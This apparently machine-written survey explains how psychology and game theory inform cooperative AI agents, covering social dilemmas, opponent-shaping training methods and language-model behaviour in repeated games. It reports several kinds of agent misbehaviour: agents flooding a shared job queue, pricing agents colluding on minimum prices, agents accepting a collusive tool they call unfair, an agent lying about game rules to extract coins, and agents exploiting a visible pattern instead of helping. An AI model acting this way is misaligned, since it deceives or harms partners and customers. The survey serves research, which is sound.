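# Building Cooperative and Ethical AI Agents: What Psychological Models of Human Cooperation Contribute

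## What do cooperation and ethical behaviour mean for an AI agent?

An AI agent is a program that pursues a goal over many steps on someone's behalf, choosing actions as well as producing words. Many agents run on large language models, the systems behind chatbots, while others learn from scratch inside a game or a simulation. Agents increasingly interact with other agents that act for different people or firms. Researchers in cooperative AI study how such agents could leave everyone better off, and some borrow from psychology, which has long studied how humans cooperate.

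Suppose two people in a small town each ask an AI agent to book a dinner table for Saturday, and six restaurants have one table left each. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* that an assistant could book every restaurant in town within minutes, let its user decide later, and cancel the rest. If only one agent does this, its user can choose among all six tables and the other user has none. If both do it, each user gets about three tables and can't get the others until the cancellations come in. If each agent had made a single booking, both users would have had a table, with four others still available. Yet an agent that faithfully serves its own user has reason to book every table it can.

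A harsher version appeared in experiments for *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), a report from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Researchers asked agents to manage job queues on a system with limited bandwidth. With no other way to coordinate, the agents set up background programs that tried to submit their jobs thirty times a second. In one run they made 2.4 million requests, of which the system accepted 117.

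Making AI agents more obedient does not ensure that they will cooperate. Hammond and colleagues argue that agents aligned with different people can still end up in conflict if those people's interests diverge. *Teaching AI Agents to Cooperate* (Centre for Human Progress, 2026) sets out a project that starts from the same point, and compares the problem to traffic jams, bank runs and depleted fisheries, which people can cause even when they act in good faith.

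### The prisoner's dilemma and its relatives

Both cases are social dilemmas, situations in which each party gains by acting selfishly but all are worse off if all do. A party cooperates when it chooses the action that serves the group, and defects when it chooses the one that serves itself but harms the group. The standard model is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose at the same time without knowing each other's choice. The payoffs below come from *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017). The first number in each cell is the agent's payoff, and the second is its partner's.

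| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Agent defects | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Suppose the agent believes its partner will cooperate with probability p. Cooperating then earns 3p points on average, while defecting earns 4p + (1 − p), or 3p + 1. Defecting earns one point more whatever p is, so in a single round the agent has no reason to cooperate even if it can predict its partner's choice perfectly. Two agents that both reason this way earn 1 point each, although they would have earned 3 each by cooperating.

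Repeating the game changes the payoff calculation, because a partner can respond to a defection in the next round. The best-known way to do this is tit-for-tat, which means cooperating in the first round and then copying the partner's last move. *Escaping the State of Nature* (2019), a paper on cooperation among learning agents, counts it among the famous products of the theory of repeated games. An agent that defects against tit-for-tat gains one point in that round (4 instead of 3). If it then goes back to cooperating, it earns 0 instead of 3 in the following round. If δ is the chance that there is a following round, the defection gains 1 point and loses 3δ on average, so cooperating is better whenever δ is above one third. The same threshold applies to an agent that defects for good. Over ten rounds, permanent defection earns 4 + 9 × 1 = 13 points, compared with 30 for steady cooperation.

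The argument that repetition sustains cooperation fails when both players know which round is last. If that is round ten, both defect in it because nothing follows. They then have no reason to cooperate in round nine either, and the same reasoning applies back to the first round. Repetition also does not get a pair out of mutual defection once they have settled into it, since an agent that tries cooperating alone earns 0. Agents that meet only once, or keep no record of whom they met, are in effect playing single rounds. Anthropic describes today's agents as entering the market with "no reputation to lose, no court to appeal to".

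Leibo and colleagues separate two motives for defecting. Greed is the temptation to earn 4 by defecting against a cooperative partner instead of 3 by cooperating. Fear is the wish to avoid earning 0 by cooperating with a partner who defects, when defecting too would earn 1. The prisoner's dilemma contains both motives, but some dilemmas contain only one. In Stag Hunt, two hunters who work together earn 4 each. If one goes after smaller prey while the other waits for the stag, the first earns 3 and the second earns 0. If both give up on the stag, each earns 1. An agent that is sure its partner will cooperate therefore has no reason to defect in Stag Hunt. Designers can reduce fear by giving agents good information about their partners, but that information does not reduce greed.

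The usual model for more than two parties is the public goods game. In one version, four players each get 10 coins and can pay any number into a common pot, which is doubled and split equally. Each coin paid in returns half a coin to the payer, so keeping it is always better for the individual. But if everyone pays in everything, each ends with 20, and if nobody pays, each ends with 10. One free-rider among three full contributors ends with 25 while they get 15. *A review of cooperation in multi-agent learning* (Du, Leibo and colleagues, 2023) uses the term "minimum viable coalition" for the smallest number of cooperators who each do better than they would if everybody defected. In this game it is three, because two contributors only break even. Dilemmas with a larger minimum viable coalition generally take more coordination to resolve.

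All these games treat cooperation as a single move, but an agent avoids over-booking or flooding a queue through hundreds of small choices. Leibo and colleagues therefore proposed the sequential social dilemma, in which "cooperative" describes a policy, meaning the agent's whole rule for turning what it observes into what it does. In their example, a game called Gathering, two agents move around a grid collecting apples worth one point each, which grow back after a delay. Each agent can also fire a beam, and two hits remove the rival from the game for a while. Firing earns no points, and its only use is to let the shooter collect apples alone while the rival is gone.

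In Gathering, the researchers classified whole policies, rather than single shots, as cooperative or defecting. They measured how often each policy fired and set two thresholds, so that policies below the lower one counted as cooperative and policies above the higher one as defecting. They then matched policies against each other for whole episodes of 1,000 steps and used the total rewards to fill in the four cells of a payoff table. The game is a social dilemma if mutual cooperation pays better than mutual defection, being exploited, and an even mix of exploiting and being exploited (3 + 3 is more than 4 + 0), and if greed, fear or both are also present. The thresholds are a judgement call, and policies between them count as neither cooperative nor defecting, which seems right because cooperativeness is a matter of degree.

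### How training changes an agent

In reinforcement learning an agent learns by trial and error from a number, the reward, that the designer attaches to what happens. The agents in Gathering kept an estimate, Q(s, a), of the total future reward to expect from taking action a in situation s. They corrected the estimate from experience by this rule:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

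Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the situation that followed, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′. The discount γ (0.99 in Gathering) makes later rewards count slightly less than immediate ones, and α sets how far each experience shifts the estimate. The agents acted entirely at random at first, and by the end of training they followed their estimates about nine times in ten. The rule does not take the other agent's apples into account. If an agent tends to get more apples after firing the beam, its estimate for firing rises.

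Multi-agent reinforcement learning trains several agents like this at once, each adjusting to rewards while the others do the same. In the simplest version, every agent treats the others as part of its environment. That environment changes as the others learn, which makes the results hard to predict.

A language-model agent, by contrast, starts with a model that has already learned from an enormous body of human writing. Developers can then fine-tune the model, which means training it further to change how it behaves. They may show it examples of good answers, or score its answers and adjust its internal weights so that high-scoring ones become more likely. The scoring can follow written principles. *Cooperative Agents*, a unit of an online course from the Cooperative AI Foundation, gives the example of Anthropic's "Constitutional AI" of 2022, in which a list of prescriptive statements directed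 the fine-tuning of Claude. The unit invites students to draft statements that would encourage cooperation between agents.

A prompt, by contrast, is text that the model reads before it acts, and it does not change the weights. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) observed that many multi-agent systems have relied on prompts, and predicted that this would change. The difference matters when judging an experiment, because a prompted agent behaves well for as long as the prompt is there and the model follows it, whereas a trained tendency stays in the weights wherever the model is used, including in situations nobody tested.

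### Being able to cooperate, being inclined to, and doing right

In *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, an agenda that helped define the field, Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020) list the abilities an agent needs in order to cooperate: understanding the beliefs and incentives of others, communicating with them, making commitments they can believe, and working within institutions such as norms and laws. An agent might have all these abilities and still withhold its help, so the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Understanding and Evaluating Cooperation-Relevant Propensities*, a call for research proposals, separates what a system can do from what it tends to do.

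*More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) measures the gap between agents' ability to cooperate and their willingness to do so. Ten copies of one language model worked for twenty rounds on tasks that each needed four pieces of information, most of them held by other agents. An agent lost nothing by sending a piece and kept its own copy. The instructions told every agent to maximize the revenue of the whole system. To isolate ability, the researchers had the software answer every request automatically, so that an agent only had to ask for the right pieces and submit its work. To isolate willingness, they automated the requests and let the agents decide whether to send the pieces. OpenAI's o3 reached 95% of the best possible result in the ability test but 15% in the willingness test. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash showed the opposite pattern, with 26% for ability and 86%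 for willingness.

Neither greed nor fear, in the payoff-table sense, can explain o3's result, because withholding earned nothing. Some of the drop may still come from the test itself. The smaller o3-mini answered 95% of requests from its own copies but scored only 17% when the software sent the requests, so the large number of automatic requests may have contributed. The models also date from 2025, and newer ones may behave differently. The practical findings seem more reliable. Step-by-step instructions doubled the output of the models that lacked competence, and a small bonus for sharing helped those that had held back.

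Being disposed to cooperate is also different from being disposed to give way. An agent that always cooperates can be exploited, because it keeps cooperating with a steady defector even though it gets 0 in every round. The Foundation warns in its call for proposals that hardly anyone would deploy such an agent, and argues in its course that most people would choose an assistant that protects their interests over one that always puts the common good first. Designers want something closer to tit-for-tat, an agent that is ready to cooperate but hard to exploit.

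Ethical behaviour covers more people than either of these, because it concerns how an agent treats everyone its actions affect, whether or not they are players in the game. Suppose two firms let agents set their prices, so that "cooperate" in the payoff table means keeping the price high and "defect" means undercutting the other firm. Two agents that reach 3, 3 have solved their dilemma with skill and a reliable disposition, but at the expense of customers, whose losses do not appear in the table. Hammond and colleagues call unwanted cooperation of this kind collusion. Anthropic's pricing agents colluded when they had a private channel, agreeing on minimum prices by the third round. Dafoe and colleagues give other examples of cooperation that societies forbid, such as students sharing answers in an exam and journal reviewers asking authors for payment.

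Ethical behaviour can also require an agent to stop cooperating. A firm that breaks with a price cartel defects on its partners but does right by its customers. Knowing what is right does not guarantee ethical behaviour either. *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (2026) describes agents that acknowledge a collusive tool is unfair and accept it anyway. A rise in cooperation alone therefore cannot show that an agent has become more ethical, because the measure may leave out people whom the cooperation harms.

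### Where psychology can enter a design

Psychologists have explained human cooperation through concern for others, insight into other minds, reputation and moral reasoning. Researchers disagree about whether these explanations carry over to machines, but a designer who wants to try them can apply them to several parts of an agent's design.

The most direct way to give an agent a cooperative motive is through its reward. Du and colleagues write the reward as the sum of the game's payoff and an intrinsic reward, a term the designer adds to represent a motive. A crude model of caring about someone sets this term to w times the partner's payoff. In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperating with a cooperator is then worth 3 + 3w, and defecting is still worth 4. Against a defector, cooperating is worth 4w and defecting 1 + w. Cooperating is worth more in both cases once w exceeds one third, so the agent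 will always cooperate, even with defectors, which makes it exploitable.

A psychological model can also shape how an agent interprets what it sees. Theory of mind is the capacity to infer what others believe, want and intend from what they do. Dafoe and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car approaching a pedestrian who is walking fast and looking at a phone. It would be useful for the car to infer whether the pedestrian knows it is there. Better inference does not change the car's goals, and the same skill would help an agent whose goal was to manipulate people.

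Other designs change the rules around the agent instead of the agent itself. For example, a booking platform could publish how often each agent cancels and let restaurants refuse those that cancel most. This approach draws on research on reputation. It works even on agents whose makers never thought about cooperation, provided that those agents respond to incentives and cannot escape their records by opening a new account.

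The easiest way to add a moral principle to a language-model agent is to put it in the prompt. For example, a designer can have the agent universalize, which means asking before it acts what would happen if everyone felt free to do the same. Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions* cites evidence that considering this question led agents to more sustainable outcomes.

Finally, psychology can supply a standard for testing. One way to test whether a moral judgement rests on reasons is to change something that should not affect it. The Centre for Human Progress cites a 2026 study that gave four leading models the same moral considerations in a different order. The reordering changed between 0% and 22% of judgements, depending on the model. Such tests may be more informative than the prisoner's dilemma, which probably appears in language models' training data and which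 they may identify as a test. *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions* recommends measuring properties such as theory of mind, altruism and compliance with norms separately, then using simulated dilemmas to check whether agents with those properties behave as predicted.

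## Can agents learn to cooperate from reward alone?

Before adding anything from psychology to an agent, a designer needs to know how much cooperation ordinary training produces. In ordinary training, each agent learns from the game's payoffs, without extra motives such as a dislike of unequal outcomes or a reward for moral conduct. *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation* (2026) sets a demanding standard for an agent that learns only from its own reward. The agent should sustain cooperation, resist exploitation, and get a partner that would otherwise defect to cooperate.

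### Why independent learners drift into defection

Suppose two agents start training on the repeated prisoner's dilemma and both choose at random. Neither responds to the other's last move, so defecting brings more reward in every round, and training moves both agents towards defection. Tit-for-tat would bring them more reward in the long run, but only once the partner has learned to respond to it. An agent that treats its partner as part of the environment does not account for how its own moves change what the partner learns.

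In *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017) ran this experiment 50 times with agents that could calculate exactly how each change to their policy would affect their long-run return. In their version, each agent loses 1 point per round if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. The independent learners ended with an average score of −1.98 per round, which is almost complete defection.

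In richer games, what agents learn depends on the environment. In Gathering, the apple-collecting game with the beam, Leibo and colleagues varied how fast apples grew back and how long a hit removed the rival. After 40 million steps of training, agents fired often where apples were scarce or a hit removed the rival for a long time, and fired less where apples were plentiful. When training changed how often an agent fired, the change was almost always an increase.

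Their other game, Wolfpack, has two wolves chasing a prey. When one wolf touches the prey, every wolf within a certain distance gets a reward, which is larger if both are close. Wolves learned to hunt together more often when this bonus or the distance was larger. Some pairs met first and then hunted, while in others one wolf found the prey and waited for its partner.

Larger neural networks made agents defect more in Gathering and less in Wolfpack. Leibo and colleagues attribute this to extra capacity helping agents learn whichever behaviour was harder. In Gathering, aiming a beam at a moving rival takes more skill than picking apples, and in Wolfpack, hunting as a pair takes more skill than hunting alone. Agents that gave more weight to future rewards defected more in both games, which the simple repeated game would not predict. In Gathering, the benefit of firing the beam comes only later.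 The networks were tiny by today's standards, with two layers of 32 units, but the results show why a more capable learner is not necessarily more cooperative.

### Learning to influence what the partner learns

Foerster and colleagues proposed a remedy called LOLA, short for learning with opponent-learning awareness. Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the numbers that fix the two agents' policies, and let V₁(θ₁, θ₂) be the long-run return of agent 1. An ordinary learner takes a small step in the direction that raises its own return, with the partner's policy held still:

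θ₁ ← θ₁ + α ∇₁V₁(θ₁, θ₂)

Here ∇₁ stands for the slope with respect to agent 1's own numbers, and α is the size of the step. A LOLA agent instead tries to raise V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂), its return after the partner's next learning step. It assumes that the partner is an ordinary learner, so that Δθ₂ = η ∇₂V₂(θ₁, θ₂), where η is the size of the partner's step. Because θ₁ appears inside Δθ₂, agent 1 can work out how a change in its own policy would alter what the partner learns. This adds a term to its update:

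α η (∇₂V₁)ᵀ ∇₁∇₂V₂

The factor ∇₂V₁ measures how much agent 1 gains when the partner's policy shifts. The factor ∇₁∇₂V₂ measures how far agent 1 can redirect the partner's learning by changing its own policy. Their product moves agent 1 toward policy changes that teach the partner to do what benefits agent 1.

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, an agent that remembers one round has a policy of five probabilities, one for cooperating in the opening round and one for cooperating after each of the four possible outcomes. With the payoffs 3, 0, 4 and 1, if agent 1 cooperates half the time whatever happens, its partner loses 1 point whenever it cooperates, so it learns to defect. If agent 1 instead cooperates with probability 0.8 after the partner has cooperated and 0.2 after it has defected, cooperating still costs the partner 1 point now, but it raises the chance that agent 1 cooperates next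 round by 0.6. Agent 1's cooperation is worth 3 points to the partner, so the partner gains an average of 1.8 points next round, more than it lost, and learns to cooperate. Agent 1 benefits too, because the partner's cooperation is worth 3 points to it each round. Even a much smaller gap between the two probabilities slows the partner's drift towards defection, so LOLA's extra term widens the gap from the start and leads towards tit-for-tat.

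Pairs of LOLA agents averaged −1.06 per round, close to the −1 of full cooperation. Foerster and colleagues put the probability that they played tit-for-tat at 81%, compared with 21% for ordinary learners. When the agents had to estimate the slopes from sampled play, the average fell to −1.17.

LOLA also did well against other kinds of learner. When a LOLA agent played an ordinary learner, it scored −1.28 and its partner −1.54. Both did better than they would have under mutual defection, and the LOLA agent did better than its partner. Foerster and colleagues then tried to exploit LOLA with an agent that anticipated LOLA's own update. That agent scored −1.17, worse than the −1.04 a LOLA agent gets with another LOLA agent. They left open whether a search that isn't limited to small gradient steps could exploit LOLA.

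The Coin Game was a harder test, in which a red and a blue agent move around a grid collecting coins. Each gets a point for any coin it takes, but loses 2 points when the other agent takes a coin of its colour. Ordinary learners took coins regardless of colour, while about 80% of the coins that LOLA agents took were their own colour. These LOLA agents had and used direct access to their partner's parameters. When agents had to infer the parameters from the partner's behaviour, as they would with a stranger, the figure fell to about 60%.

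Another flaw in LOLA is that when both agents use it, each wrongly assumes that the other is an ordinary learner. *COLA* (2022) calls the resulting behaviour "arrogant", since each agent tries to shape the other without adapting to being shaped. *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games* (2018) traces LOLA's failures to the same behaviour, in which each agent presses ahead because it expects the other to respond.

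### Advantage Alignment

Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, reached a similar effect without imagining the partner's next update. Their method uses advantages, which many training methods already calculate. An advantage is the difference between the return an agent can expect after a particular move and the return it could expect before it. Ordinary training makes moves with a positive advantage more likely. Advantage Alignment replaces agent 1's advantage at time t with

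A*(t) = A₁(t) + β γ S(t) A₂(t)

Here A₂(t) is the partner's advantage at time t, β sets the strength of the extra term, and γ is the discount factor. S(t) adds up agent 1's own past advantages, with recent ones counting most. If play has gone well for agent 1, S(t) is positive and training reinforces moves that help the partner. If play has gone badly, S(t) is negative and training reinforces moves that hurt the partner.

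Take β = 1 and γ = 0.9, and suppose that cooperating now has an advantage of −0.5 for agent 1 and +1.5 for the partner. If agent 1's advantage in the last round was +2, S(t) is 1.8 and the adjusted advantage is −0.5 + 0.9 × 1.8 × 1.5, or about +1.9. Training then makes cooperation more likely, even though its advantage for agent 1 alone is negative. If agent 1's advantage in the last round was −2, the adjusted advantage is about −2.9 and training makes cooperation less likely. The formula amounts to direct reciprocity, although Duque and colleagues derived it by assuming that the partner tries to maximize its return and chooses actions more often the more it expects to gain from them.

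Advantage Alignment is considerably simpler than LOLA. LOLA needs the partner's parameters and a calculation of how one agent's slope depends on the other's policy, whereas Advantage Alignment multiplies numbers that training has already produced. Duque and colleagues prove that LOLA's extra term also consists of products of the two agents' advantages, and that their own term vanishes at any Nash equilibrium, a pair of policies where neither agent can gain by changing its policy alone. The term therefore doesn't disturb stable cooperation, but it also can't move a pair out of permanent mutual defection, which is an equilibrium too.

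In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, Advantage Alignment produced a strategy close to tit-for-tat. Duque and colleagues also tested it in Commons Harvest, where seven agents eat apples that regrow only if other apples remain nearby. Five copies of the trained agent played alongside two agents that over-harvested. On a scale where a random agent scores 0 and a long-trained selfish agent scores 1, Advantage Alignment averaged 1.63, and no rival method averaged more than 0.94. The researchers followed the rules of an earlier contest and reported the best of ten training runs, so the score reflects the method's best rather than its typical performance.

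### Training language models on game rewards

*Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues, 2025) found that language models drift into defection too, even though they start from human writing, which is full of cooperative habits. The researchers trained small models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families against copies of themselves, with each copy learning from its own reward. In a ten-round prisoner's dilemma with the actions disguised as "A" and "B", every model's payoff started above the level for mutual defection and fell towards it. In two bargaining games, the Qwen models briefly did better before collapsing, and the others went straight to greedy play.

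One of those games, Trust-and-Split, lets the players talk. In each round, each player privately receives rock, paper or scissors. The player with the winning hand values each of ten coins at 10 points, and the other values them at 1. After exchanging messages, both players claim a number of coins, and if the claims total more than ten, the game divides the coins in proportion to them. If the players tell the truth and give all the coins to whoever values them more, each earns 100 points in some rounds and 0 in others, an average of 50. If both always claim everything, each gets five coins, worth 50 points in some rounds and 5 in others, an average of 27.5. Ordinary training produced agents that told the truth about their hands and then claimed all the coins.

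Piche and colleagues then trained Qwen-2.5-7B with Advantage Alignment, which they chose because LOLA's computational requirements grow with the square of the number of parameters. For comparison, they trained unconditional cooperators by rewarding each agent for the sum of both payoffs. The table gives average points per round in Trust-and-Split over eight training runs.

| First agent | Second agent | First earns | Second earns |
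|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | Ordinary training | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Summed rewards | Summed rewards | 49.9 | 49.9 |
| Summed rewards | Ordinary training | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 41.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | Ordinary training | 26.2 | 30.0 |
| Advantage Alignment | Summed rewards | 44.9 | 37.1 |

Agents trained on summed rewards do best with each other and worst with a greedy partner. Agents trained with Advantage Alignment gain less from cooperation but are better protected against greedy partners. Part of the shortfall comes from two of the eight runs, which ended in greedy play. If those two earned 27.5, the other six averaged about 46.

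But the agents took advantage of partners that always cooperated, as the bottom row shows. They also did so in the other bargaining game, earning 134 points to the cooperator's 103. An agent that learns to reciprocate only because it increases its reward has no reason to spare a partner that never retaliates.

For a more severe test of exploitability, Piche and colleagues froze one agent and trained a new one to earn as much as possible against it. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, a far larger model set to reason only briefly, began to do worse after the new agent had trained for about 50 steps. The new agent had learned to claim that scissors beat rock, and GPT-OSS-120B accepted the claim and gave up its coins. GPT-5 nano failed in a similar way in a single run. When the frozen opponent was an Advantage Alignment agent, the new agent found no way to exploit it and learned to cooperate. This is strong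 evidence that the Advantage Alignment agent is robust in this game, though stronger models given time to reason might also have caught the lie.

Telling the untrained model to play tit-for-tat worked in the prisoner's dilemma but did not produce robust cooperation in the bargaining games. The ability to influence how a partner learns does not in itself make an agent cooperative. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) presents a method that gives language models this ability in repeated games, and Piche and colleagues describe its agents as steering partners into outcomes where the agents can exploit them.

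### When a team's score hides who is cooperating

A rising score does not always mean that agents are working together. In *Training Small LLMs as Spatial Multi-Agent Policies*, Mao and Perrault (2026) trained models of 2 to 4 billion parameters to act in three grid games. All the agents on a team received the same reward, so the study did not test self-interested learning. The untrained models earned nothing when they chose single movements. In Cleanup, where seven agents must clear a polluted river before apples will grow, one model chose the cleaning beam in 96% of its moves but never turned to face the dirt.

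Mao and Perrault replaced the movement keys with a short menu of feasible actions, such as "clean dirt" or "eat apple", and gave each agent its own small set of trainable weights. The Cleanup teams then collected between 60 and 106 apples per episode, depending on the model. In the team they examined closely, three agents ate, three cleaned and one barely moved. The cleaners ate no apples. This makes sense under a shared reward, but an agent rewarded only for its own apples would have no reason to clean if it ate none.

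Agents learned to coordinate where the task required it, but only a record of what each agent did could show this. In a cooking game called Overcooked, a two-agent team delivered about six soups per episode, but one cook did nearly everything and the other spent 72% of its choices waiting. In a kitchen that neither cook could manage alone, the trained pair delivered 7.6 soups, and neither cook delivered any without its partner. In Commons Harvest, the score understated the effect of training. The number of apples rose only from 77 to 98, but about 2.5 of the six apple patches survived to the end, whereas the untrained agents had destroyed all six by the halfway point.

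### Cooperation from varied partners

Shaping methods build a theory of how the partner learns into the training rule. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, got cooperation from ordinary reinforcement learning by changing which partners the agents trained with. They trained small sequence models, which can adapt to what happened earlier in an episode, on a 100-round prisoner's dilemma. Each agent played half its games against another learning agent and half against randomly drawn fixed strategies, each defined by five probabilities, as in LOLA's experiments. Nobody told the agents which kind of partner they faced.

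The explanation runs through extortion, which here means rewarding a partner's cooperation just enough to keep it cooperating while taking the larger share. Weis and colleagues tested each step separately:

1. Agents trained only against random fixed strategies learned to work out during a game whom they were facing and to adjust their play.
2. The researchers froze one of these adaptable agents and trained a newcomer against it. The newcomer learned to extort it.
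3. They then paired two extorters. Each pushed the other to cooperate more, first within a game and then, as training continued, in their lasting policies.

The cooperation disappeared when agents trained only against other learners, and also when the researchers told them at the start whom they were playing. An agent with that information doesn't need to adapt during the game, so its partner cannot influence it.

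This is encouraging for language models, because they also adapt to what they read and developers already train them on varied material. But the experiment used small networks in one two-player game, and some kinds of variety don't lead to cooperation. When Piche and colleagues had language models play against stored earlier versions of themselves, every run without the Advantage Alignment term still ended in greedy play. An agent's earlier versions may be too similar for it to gain from adapting to them.

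### Paying partners to cooperate

Learning agents can also reward each other. *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (Altmann, Phan and colleagues, 2026) reviews several ways of doing this. In gifting, rewarding a partner is an extra action an agent can choose. In LIO, each agent learns how much to reward the others in response to what they do. In MATE, agents exchange tokens of fixed value. The token must be worth at least as much as an agent loses by cooperating with a defector instead of defecting too, and at least a third of what it gains by defecting against a cooperator instead of cooperating. If the payoffs are 3 for mutual cooperation, 0 for being exploited, 4 for exploiting a cooperator and 1 for mutual defection, a token of 1 is enough.

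Multiplying every payoff by ten leaves the dilemma the same, but a token of 1 is no longer enough. In Altmann and colleagues' test, LIO cooperated under the original payoffs but deteriorated when they rescaled the payoffs.

Altmann and colleagues' own method, DRIVE, ties the payment to the difference between the agents' rewards. An agent that has done at least as well as it expected reports its reward to its neighbours. Each neighbour subtracts that reward from its own recent average, and both agents adjust their rewards by the difference. If a defector has just earned 4 from a partner that averages 0, the difference is −4, so the defector's reward falls to 0 and the partner's rises to 4. Defecting against a cooperator now earns less than the 3 points for cooperating, and this remains true if all the payoffs are multiplied by ten. They prove that DRIVE makes cooperation individually worthwhile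 in any prisoner's dilemma, but not that agents will always learn to cooperate.

The scheme depends on every agent reporting its reward truthfully and accepting the deduction. A firm whose agent has profited at a rival's expense would do better to report no reward. The scheme therefore suits agents run by a single operator or on a platform that can enforce the exchange.

### What breaks outside the training game

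The training is feasible for a laboratory but needs a lot of computing for such a simple task. Piche and colleagues needed about 48 hours on one high-end graphics processor for each Trust-and-Split run, with a small model and ten-round games. Instability is the greater problem. When they applied the same settings to another model, Olmo3 7B, all three runs broke down and the model produced malformed text. They also had to vary the strength of the alignment term between games. If it was too large, agents could raise the term by doing badly themselves, because a poor record and harm to the partner are both negative values, and multiplying them gives a positive number.

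Training also requires the partner's advantages, but the trained agent can play without them. A company can supply them when its agents train against copies of themselves, but it will rarely know what rewards a competitor's agent receives.

Reciprocity is harder to target in larger groups. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) gives a version of Advantage Alignment for any number of agents, which multiplies how well an agent has done so far by the current advantage of each other agent and adds up the results. When there are only two agents, only the other agent can be responsible for a loss, but with seven, the formula gives the same credit for hurting a bystander as for hurting the agent that caused the loss. Results on Commons Harvest show that the method can still work in a group, but it would need a record of who did what to target the right agent.

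There is less evidence that these agents cooperate with unfamiliar partners than the exploitability tests suggest. Piche and colleagues always matched learned agents from corresponding training runs, so their results do not show whether two agents that had learned to cooperate separately would cooperate with each other. Duque and colleagues paired agents from different runs in their smaller games, and the agents still cooperated. None of these experiments included people.

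Apparent success can disappear completely when conditions change. In *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Malenfant (2026) built a game in which each agent chooses among several options, one of them secretly unsafe. Only the other agent can find out which one, and to do so it must pay a fee and give up a reward of its own. He used an automatic method to rewrite the models' prompts to raise the group's score, without changing their weights. With the model Muse Spark 1.1, team success rose from 22% to 100%, while the share of opportunities in which an agent paid to help fell from 51% to 0.3%. The new prompts told the agents to avoid the option with the highest visible value, which had always been the unsafe one.

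Malenfant then tested the rewritten prompts without that pattern. Their success rate fell to 12.5% when the unsafe option no longer depended on visible value, and to zero when the lowest-valued option was unsafe. With its original prompt, the same model succeeded 89% and 100% of the time under those conditions. Claude Opus 4.8 also reached 100% with each of three rewritten prompts before the change, but only the prompt that kept agents paying for information still worked afterwards.

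He proposes training agents on sets of games that look identical but hide different facts, and crediting help only if it improves the outcome in every version. Agents then can't rely on a visible pattern instead of the help, and those trained this way kept paying for information when conditions changed. The smaller models still often failed to act on warnings. The method also requires a designer who knows in advance what the agents should find out for one another.

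## How do off-the-shelf language models behave in social dilemmas?

Most users of language-model agents take the model as released, without training it further on games against other agents. The developer has already trained it to follow instructions and be helpful, which affects how it treats partners. Researchers have tested this behavior since 2023, at first in ten-round games and more recently in simulated clinics and software projects.

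### GPT-4's unforgiving play

In *Playing repeated games with large language models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4, two older OpenAI models, Claude 2 and Llama 2 play 144 two-player games for ten rounds each. The preprint dates from May 2023, so these models are several generations old. They also could not write out their reasoning, because the researchers described the payoffs and the moves so far and asked for a single letter in reply.

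In the prisoner's dilemma, each player earned 8 points for mutual cooperation and 5 for mutual defection, while a lone defector earned 10 and its partner 0. One scripted partner defected in the first round and cooperated in the other nine. GPT-4 cooperated in the first round and defected in every round after that. Because the partner did not retaliate, GPT-4 earned 90 points over those nine rounds, whereas it would have earned 72 by forgiving the first defection and cooperating. But together the two players earned only 10 points a round, when mutual cooperation would have earned them 16.

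GPT-4 behaved much the same when Akata and colleagues reordered the options, relabelled them or changed the cover story. It did not seem to misunderstand its partner either, since it defected in all ten rounds even when they told it in advance that the partner would defect once and then cooperate. Telling it that the other player sometimes makes mistakes made it more forgiving, as it does with people.

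GPT-4's other weakness was turn-taking. In a game called Battle of the Sexes, a couple want to spend the evening together, but one prefers football and the other ballet. If they go together, the one who gets their favourite earns 10 points and the other earns 7. They earn nothing if they go separately. People often settle into alternating, which gives each an average of 8.5. Against a partner that alternated, GPT-4 chose its own favourite every time. The two chose the same event only every other round, so GPT-4 averaged 5 points and its partner 3.5, both less than the 8.5 they would have averaged by taking turns.

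When asked, GPT-4 correctly predicted an alternating partner's next move from the fifth round on, but it didn't use these predictions when choosing its own moves. Akata and colleagues then had it predict its partner's move before choosing its own, and it began to take turns. They tested both versions with 195 people. In Battle of the Sexes, people coordinated more often and scored higher with the version that predicted first. In the prisoner's dilemma, that version slightly increased mutual cooperation but did not change people's scores.

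### Newer models differ widely

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games. The models were similarly good at coordination and strategic reasoning, but their cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% to 71.5%. People cooperate about 37% of the time in one-round prisoner's dilemmas. The table shows three contrasting models.

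| Model | Cooperation overall | After partner cooperated | After partner defected | In the last of ten rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 71.5% | 92.8% | 4.5% | 56.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 56.2% | 77.5% | 2.8% | 0% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 1.5% | 2.1% | 1.0% | under 2.7% |

Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro both reciprocate, and they would look fairly similar if their behaviour were averaged over all rounds. In the last round, when a partner can no longer retaliate, Gemini 3 Pro always defected, while Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated more than half the time. People cooperate in 10 to 20% of last rounds. Affonso suggests that the Claude models may value cooperation for its own sake, but adds that they may not have applied the reasoning that favours defection at the end.

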